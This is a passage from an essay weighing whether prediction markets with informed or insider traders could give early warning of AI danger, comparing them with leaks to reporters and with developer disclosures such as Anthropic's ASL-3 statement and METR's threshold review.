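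It also suggests that an independent researcher who owes nobody confidentiality and finds signs of danger in public documents could sensibly buy shares and publish the analysis soon afterwards. In *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Todd Haugh and two other professors of business law support trading on lawfully acquired knowledge. Their example is a TikTok creator who timed national anthem rehearsals outside the Super Bowl stadium and reportedly made more than $50,000. They would still ban trading on misappropriated secrets, which would prevent an employee from buying shares and then publishing in the same way.

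Hanson thinks that a law barring government employees from prediction markets should, by the same logic, bar them from talking to reporters. This is a fair challenge to anyone who welcomes leaks to the press but not to markets. A reporter, though, can ask for evidence, seek the company's reply and leave out details that would help an attacker. Reporters also don't usually pay their sources, so an employee who contacts one has less reason to wait for a profitable moment.

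A developer's disclosure can give much earlier warning than the suspicious bets have. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it said that the model didn't need ASL-3 protections but that near-future models might. Anyone who read this had about three months' notice of the possibility.

Disclosure can be late too. METR published its review of Anthropic's automated-research threshold nearly four months after the date by which the models had plausibly crossed it. Hanson would want insiders to fill this kind of gap. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold, so their bets would have pushed the price down.
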